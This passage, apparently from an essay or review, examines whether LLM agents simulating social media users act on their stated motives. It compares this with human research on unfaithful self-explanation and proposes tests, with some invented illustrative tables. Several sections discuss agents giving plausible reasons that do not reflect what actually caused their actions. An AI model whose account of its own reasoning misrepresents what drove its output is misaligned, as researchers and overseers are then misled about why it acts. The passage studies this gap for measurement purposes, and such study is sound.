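Bojic, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of comparison for likes in *LLM Agents Predict Social Media Reactions but Do Not Outperform Text Classifiers*. They surveyed 1,511 people in Serbia and recorded their reactions to social media posts. Each person reacted to 56 posts, according to *Can you out-predict the AI?*, a web page about the study. The researchers then gave 27 language models the survey answers as personas and had the models predict each person's reactions.

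When the agents could like, dislike, comment, share or not react, they were right 70.7% of the time. But accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is much more common than the others.

For a second test, with only likes and dislikes, the researchers therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If *TP* and *TN* are the numbers of correctly predicted likes and dislikes, *FP* is the number of dislikes predicted as likes and *FN* is the number of likes predicted as dislikes, then

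MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

The score is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. The agents scored 0.29. A conventional text classifier, which weighted words by how often they appeared and how distinctive they were, scored 0.36. If likes and dislikes were equally common and equally easy to predict, these scores would correspond to accuracies of 64.5% and 68%.

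The agents beat predictions based only on demographic information, so the text of the posts helped them. The classifier did better than the agents, but it learned from examples of people's reactions, while the agents received none. Agents are therefore not the best choice when such examples are available, but a researcher couldn't train the classifier without examples.

Bojic and colleagues measured how well an agent predicts a person, not how well an agent's stated motives predict what it does. Their study is still relevant because it shows how much of a reaction can be predicted from the words in a post and a persona. Any test of stated motives has to show that they improve on predictions made from those words alone.

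### Why the results differ

The studies reach different conclusions partly because they set different tasks. In Smolin and Wilder's study, each decision depends on one uncertain fact, so a stated probability contains most of what the model needs to decide. In a conversation, whether an agent agrees also depends on what its partner says. Whether to like a friend's holiday photo may not depend on any uncertain fact. Smolin and Wilder's result is therefore most relevant to flagging false posts and least relevant to ordinary likes and follows.

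The models differ too. Mannekote and colleagues and Mooney and colleagues tested only models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, all much weaker than the strongest available now. Smolin and Wilder also tested Llama 3.1 70B and the Gemma 3 models, and found that weaker models' statements generally predicted their decisions less well. A newer model might pass more of the conversation tests, but we can't infer that from its performance on kidney disease.

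More capable models also didn't reliably behave more like people in the security and privacy tests. GPT-4.1 scored 50.4, about 10 points below the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's results, because a model can become more predictable from its own statements without behaving more like a person.

The studies' different measures explain much of the remaining disagreement. Smolin and Wilder learn from examples how each model's beliefs relate to its decisions, so a model that acts at an unusual threshold can still be predictable. Mooney and colleagues specify the relationship in advance and fail any model that departs from it. Fitting a predictive formula to Mooney and colleagues' conversations and testing it on new ones would show how much of the apparent conflict comes from this difference in method.

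### A held-out test

None of these studies tests whether an agent's stated motives predict its own later likes, flags and follows on a feed. A researcher could do so in four steps:

1. *Ask first.* Before the simulation starts, each agent states what would lead it to like, share or flag a post, and how often it expects to do so for several topics.
2. *Record everything.* The log includes every post that each agent sees, along with its position and like count, so that ignored posts count too.
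3. *Hold out later actions.* The researcher fits the predictions to, say, the first ten rounds and tests them on the next ten, using posts that didn't appear earlier.
4. *Compare with simpler predictions.* The same statistical method makes forecasts with and without the stated motives.

A stated motive could seem to predict behaviour because of the agent's past action frequencies, its persona or the post. Predictions based on the motive should therefore be compared with simpler predictions based on each of these alone, and on all three together.

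Past frequencies matter because agents often keep doing what they did before. When Gu and colleagues compared simulated users' opinions with real ones, accuracy over all users was typically 80–90%, mostly because few people changed their stance. Among those who did, the language models were right in about 34–46% of cases, compared with 33% for a simulation that made random changes. An agent's earlier actions may also make a description of it unnecessary. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager (2026) found that written biographies became redundant once a model had further training and could read a user's past behaviour.

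The persona matters because an agent's stated motive may only repeat it. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a simple classifier correctly identified which of 43 personas had written a post or comment 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. If an agent with a nurse persona says "As a nurse, I share health news", the word "nurse" in the persona may predict what it shares as well as the stated motive does.

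The post-only prediction should use the post's position and like count as well as its text, since these can strongly affect engagement. The table shows two possible sets of MCC results, again invented.

| Information used | If motives only repeat the rest | If motives add information |
|---|---|---|
| past action frequencies | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| persona | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| post | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| all three | 0.38 | 0.38 |
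| post and stated motives | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| all three and stated motives | 0.38 | 0.45 |

In both columns, the post and the stated motives together predict better than any one of the simpler kinds of information. Only the last row shows whether the motives improve prediction. MCC is a better measure here than accuracy because agents ignore most posts. If an agent acts on 2 of 25 posts, predicting that it will ignore all of them is 92% accurate.

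The researcher should run the test twice, with and without the agent's statement in its memory. If the statement improves predictions only when the agent can read it, the agent may be following its own statement, as the Llama models seemed to do in the Trust Game. If the statement also improves predictions when the agent can't read it, the model can describe in advance how it will play the persona. Even then, the statement may become outdated, since agents in the persuasion testbed often changed their position without saying so. Repeating the question to a separate copy of the agent every few rounds would show how quickly that happens.

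The same data can answer the question at each level. For single actions, the researcher compares the MCCs. For individual agents, the researcher compares how often each one said it would share or flag posts with how often it did. For the population, one run provides only one total per action, so the researcher needs many runs with different agents or conditions. Liu and colleagues' claim that stated motives don't predict popularity is also about the population level.

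## Whether a gap is a fault when people have one too

People who say they care about accuracy sometimes share rumours, and people often give confident reasons for choices that had other causes. One could therefore defend agents whose stated reasons don't match their actions by arguing that a realistic simulated user should sometimes say one thing and do another, as people do.

Both premises are reasonable, but they justify only the kinds of inconsistency that people show, and only at about the rate people show them. Psychologists have measured several kinds, and most look quite different from an agent flagging a post and giving a reason that praises it.

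### Wrong reasons that fit the choice

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it mattered. An agent that likes the top post in its feed and cites the post's content as its reason may be making the same kind of error.

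In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the average frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

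Nisbett and Nancy Bellows studied where such explanations come from. Women read a job application in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee during her interview. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed the effects from brief descriptions of the details.

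| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were right about intelligence and mostly wrong about the rest, and the outsiders gave much the same answers. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their judgements by applying common theories about what usually causes such judgements, not by observing the actual causes. Those theories are sometimes correct.

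Each correlation is based on only five details, so the values are rough. But the comparison with outsiders would also work for agents. A researcher could show a second copy of the model the post and the action, and ask why somebody might have acted that way. If the copy's reasons resemble the agent's, the agent's reasons contain little that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

These experiments show that people can be wrong about their reasons, but they don't measure how often this happens in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected mistakes. They also acknowledge that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that some people may have correctly named a cause that mattered more than the one under study.

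The explanations were also consistent with the choices. No shopper is reported to have chosen one pair as the best and then praised another. The experiments therefore support calling an agent realistic when it gives a plausible but unfaithful reason, but not when it flags a post and calls it excellent advice.

### Attitudes and later behaviour

Other research compares people's attitudes with what they later do, much as the predictive tests on agents compare stated beliefs with later choices. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace, Paulson and colleagues, 2005) combined 797 studies. The average correlation between attitude and behaviour was 0.41 when social pressure and the difficulty of the behaviour were both average, and 0.30 when both were one standard deviation above average.

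If half of all people favoured an action and half took it, a correlation of 0.41 between attitude and action would mean that about 70% acted in line with their attitude. A correlation of 0.30 would mean 65%, and a correlation of zero would mean 50%. So a simulated user that always acted on its attitudes would be unrealistically consistent.

The size of the gap also depends on how people formed their attitudes. Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, pooled 128 experimental conditions in which 4,598 people formed attitudes towards something new to them. Attitudes predicted behaviour better when they were easy to recall and stable over time, and when people had direct experience with the subject or expressed the attitude often.

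By that evidence, a persona who has posted about vaccines for years should act on her views more reliably than one who first read about them yesterday. If agents playing these two personas contradict themselves equally often, the simulation is probably wrong about at least one of them, even if their average rate matches people's.

### Sharing news without believing it

The closest human parallel to a mismatch between an agent's stated reasons and its actions on a feed comes from research on false news. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed about 1,000 Americans 36 headlines, half of them false. They randomly assigned each person either to judge whether the headlines were accurate or to say whether they would consider sharing them.

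When a false headline suited their politics, people asked about sharing were willing to share it 37.4% of the time, but people in the other group rated it accurate only 18.2% of the time. For one false story, about "migrant caravaners" arrested with suicide vests, 51.1% of Republicans in the first group were willing to share it and 15.7% of those in the second rated it accurate. Yet when the researchers asked how important it was to share only accurate content, the most common answer was "extremely important".

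Nobody was asked about both accuracy and sharing for the same headline, so the experiment didn't directly observe anyone contradicting themselves. But random assignment made the two groups comparable, so the difference between them gives a minimum. In at least 19% of cases (37.4 − 18.2), a person would consider sharing a false headline that suited their politics without judging it accurate. The true figure is higher if some people who would judge such a headline accurate wouldn't consider sharing it.

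In a later experiment with 710 people, one group had to assess each headline's accuracy immediately before deciding whether to share it, while another group only decided whether to share. By comparing the two groups, Pennycook and colleagues attributed 51% of the willingness to share false headlines to inattention, 33% to mistaken belief, and 16% to people caring more about something else, such as their party, than about accuracy.

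On these figures, people wouldn't have judged accurate about two-thirds of the false headlines they were willing to share (51% + 16%). Making them think about accuracy removed about three-quarters of those cases (51/67). The human gap therefore shrinks sharply when people pay attention to accuracy. It is also larger for headlines that favour their own side. In the first experiment, whether a headline matched people's politics changed their willingness to share it by 19 percentage points but their judgement of its accuracy by only 10.

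These were answers to survey questions, and people may behave differently on a real platform. Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, compared such answers with actual sharing on Twitter for 68 headlines. The fraction of survey participants willing to share a headline correlated at 0.47 with the logarithm of its shares on Twitter (the abstract gives 0.44 for 67 headlines). An increase of 17 percentage points in willingness was associated with ten times as many shares.

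The result supports using surveys to predict which headlines will spread. But the survey participants and the Twitter users were different people, so it doesn't show whether someone who said they would share a headline would actually do so.

In *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025), respondents said how willing they would be to donate their social media data to researchers in hypothetical scenarios. Nine months later, the researchers invited the same people to donate it. The correlation between willingness and actual donation was only 0.28, and different factors predicted the two. The study concerned sharing personal data, not news.

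Researchers can also check whether people describe their past behaviour correctly by comparing their answers with platform activity records those people donate. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2026), in *The Accuracy of Survey Measures on Political Activity on Facebook*, did this for survey answers about political activity. Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the accuracy of self-reported Instagram behavior*, did the same for detailed questions about Instagram use.

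This method could provide a better standard for agents because it links people's statements to their own actions. But people who misreport how often they post may simply misremember. To judge agents' stated reasons, researchers would also have to ask people why they took particular actions, because activity logs don't record reasons.

### The person's gap and the model's gap

Evidence that people's stated reasons and actions also differ can excuse an agent's mismatch only if the person it portrays would show the same mismatch. Suppose a persona values accuracy but is less careful with stories that flatter her party. An agent playing her well would say that she shares only true news but would sometimes share a false story, so the inconsistency would not be a fault in the agent.

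There can also be a gap between the reason a model gives and what caused its output. The agent might share the false story because the program presented its persona as bullet points instead of prose, then write that the story matters to her community. The person being simulated has no equivalent of a prompt's formatting, so this gap can't count as realism.

The stocking shoppers were also swayed by something irrelevant and gave another reason, so a realistic simulated shopper should do the same. It should favour the right-most pair about as strongly as people did, then cite the sort of qualities they cited. If it favours the left-most pair because of a quirk of the model, it has made a different error from theirs, even though its explanation sounds just as human.

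Counting mismatches doesn't separate the two kinds of gap. Suppose two agents with the same persona run on different models, and each sees 100 false headlines. Both say they share only news they believe. A mismatch is a headline that an agent shares but a separate copy of it rates as inaccurate. The table shows invented results.

| Test | Mismatches, agent A | Mismatches, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary feed | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
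| only headlines that suit the persona's politics | 16 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| only headlines that don't | 4 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| agent rates each headline before deciding | 5 of 100 | 19 of 100 |
| persona rewritten from bullet points to prose | 20 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

Agent A's gap, like people's, is larger for headlines on its own side and falls by three-quarters when the agent has to consider accuracy. Agent B's gap hardly changes in either case, but it nearly disappears when the persona's format changes. A researcher who reported only the 20% gap that both agents show would have called them equally realistic.

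Comparing the size of the gap with people's wouldn't help much either. For headlines that suit the persona's politics, the rates are 32% and 20%, both above the human minimum of 19%. Liu and colleagues compared agents with 204 people but didn't measure this gap.

Agent A's gap could still have a different cause from people's. Its model may have learned from published research how participants respond in experiments on false news, and may reproduce that pattern without anything like inattention. An experiment less likely to be in its training data would be a better test.

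### The same action for different reasons

Kim and Boggust argue in *What People Almost Did* (September 2026) that no amount of matching behaviour can establish the process behind it. In one of their examples, a teenager drafts a post about a bad day, worries that friends will pass on screenshots of it, and deletes it. Another teenager never thinks of posting. Neither posts anything, but only the first has a problem that a platform could solve by giving users more control over their audience.

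In another example, two pregnant women miss an automated health call. One shares a phone with her household, and the other distrusts the caller. A simulation could predict the number of missed calls perfectly but get the reasons wrong, leading a health service to build trust when it needed another way to reach people.

Totals can also hide changes in reasons over time. A platform's posting rate may stay the same for years while the people who post and their reasons change completely.

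Kim and Boggust propose judging simulations by *representational adequacy*, meaning that the agents reason like the people they represent, at least in the respects that matter for the researcher's claim. They distinguish this from faithfulness. Suppose an agent playing the first teenager deletes the draft and writes that her friends might share it, when the actual cause is that the model's training discourages posts about distress. A teenager would give that reason, but it is unfaithful. If the agent had mentioned its training instead, the reason would be faithful but would not represent how a teenager thinks.

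Kim and Boggust's definition uses two standards that can conflict, and they don't resolve the conflict. In one place, they ask whether an agent's reasoning matches what people *would say*, and in others, whether it preserves the process behind people's behaviour. An agent that praised the knit would match what the stocking shoppers said, but not what caused their choice. Kim and Boggust acknowledge that people have only partial access to their own reasoning, and suggest combining participants' accounts with existing research. They offer no measure of adequacy and call measuring it an open problem.

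In their March 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao reach a similar conclusion without relying on agents' reasons. They argue that developers optimise agents to stay in character and sound coherent, so an agent can produce a convincing transcript while making decisions in the wrong way. Further training on stories might improve how an agent describes its motives without making it act on them when its incentives change.

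They recommend changing one part of a simulation at a time. Agents' decisions should respond sensibly to incentives, a change to the feed or the rules should have a stable effect, and conclusions should stay the same when the prompt is reworded. In the invented example, agent B would fail the last check. An agent can't pass these checks by explaining itself well, which is an advantage over reading its stated reasons. But a simulation's responses can be stable and still differ from people's, so researchers also need human data for comparison.

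Li and Tao also respond to the view that sufficiently humanlike agents would produce realistic societies by themselves, arguing that social outcomes depend on what people can see and do as well. The same population may behave differently under another moderation policy or recommendation algorithm. This is a sound argument against relying only on better agents, although their paper contains no new experiment measuring the size of these effects.

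### Forecasts and explanations

A researcher who only wants to know how many times users will share a post may not care why they share it. Kim and Boggust accept that matching behaviour is enough for a simulation "used solely for prediction". Bojic and colleagues' text classifier, which gave no reasons, predicted likes and dislikes better than agents did.

This defence works if researchers have checked the forecasts against real behaviour under similar conditions. It is weaker when they use the simulation to predict the effect of something new. Suppose two simulations both forecast that a fact-checker's warning will reduce the sharing of false posts by 40%. In one, agents share less because they believe the verdict, and in the other because the model's training makes them avoid any post with a label. Agents in both might write, "The fact-checker says this is false."

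Suppose the platform also wants to label accurate posts as "checked and true". Agents that believe verdicts may share these posts more, while agents that avoid labels will share them less. A researcher who had trusted the stated reasons would expect sharing to increase in both simulations. The original forecast was correct, but the researcher could not have told from it that one of the simulations would fail under the new rule.

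The same example shows why a correct total isn't enough to explain a moderation rule. The agents' stated reasons are evidence that the rule works by changing beliefs only if they are faithful. Without faithful reasons, the researcher needs an experiment that varies the verdict and the presence of a label separately. The explanation would still apply only to the agents until a similar experiment showed that people respond the same way.

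Even faithful reasons may not explain how a rule works. If a platform limits the spread of false posts by showing them to fewer agents, the agents who never see a post have no reason to give for not sharing it, and the explanation is instead in the log of what each agent saw.

The table shows how the requirements differ between uses.

| Use of the simulation | What has to match people | Do stated reasons have to be faithful? |
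|---|---|---|
| forecasting totals under familiar conditions | the totals | no |
| choosing between moderation rules | the change in behaviour under each rule | no, if tests on people support the forecasts |
| explaining why a rule works | the causes of the change | yes, if the reasons are the evidence |
| finding out why users stay silent | what they considered before deciding not to post | yes, if the reasons are the evidence |
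| suggesting ideas to test on people | nothing yet | no |
| studying how people explain themselves | the explanations, including their errors | no |

In the last case, an agent whose stated reasons always match its actions could even be a poor subject. A researcher studying how shoppers explain their choices would want an agent that picks the right-most stockings because of their position but says it chose them for the knit.
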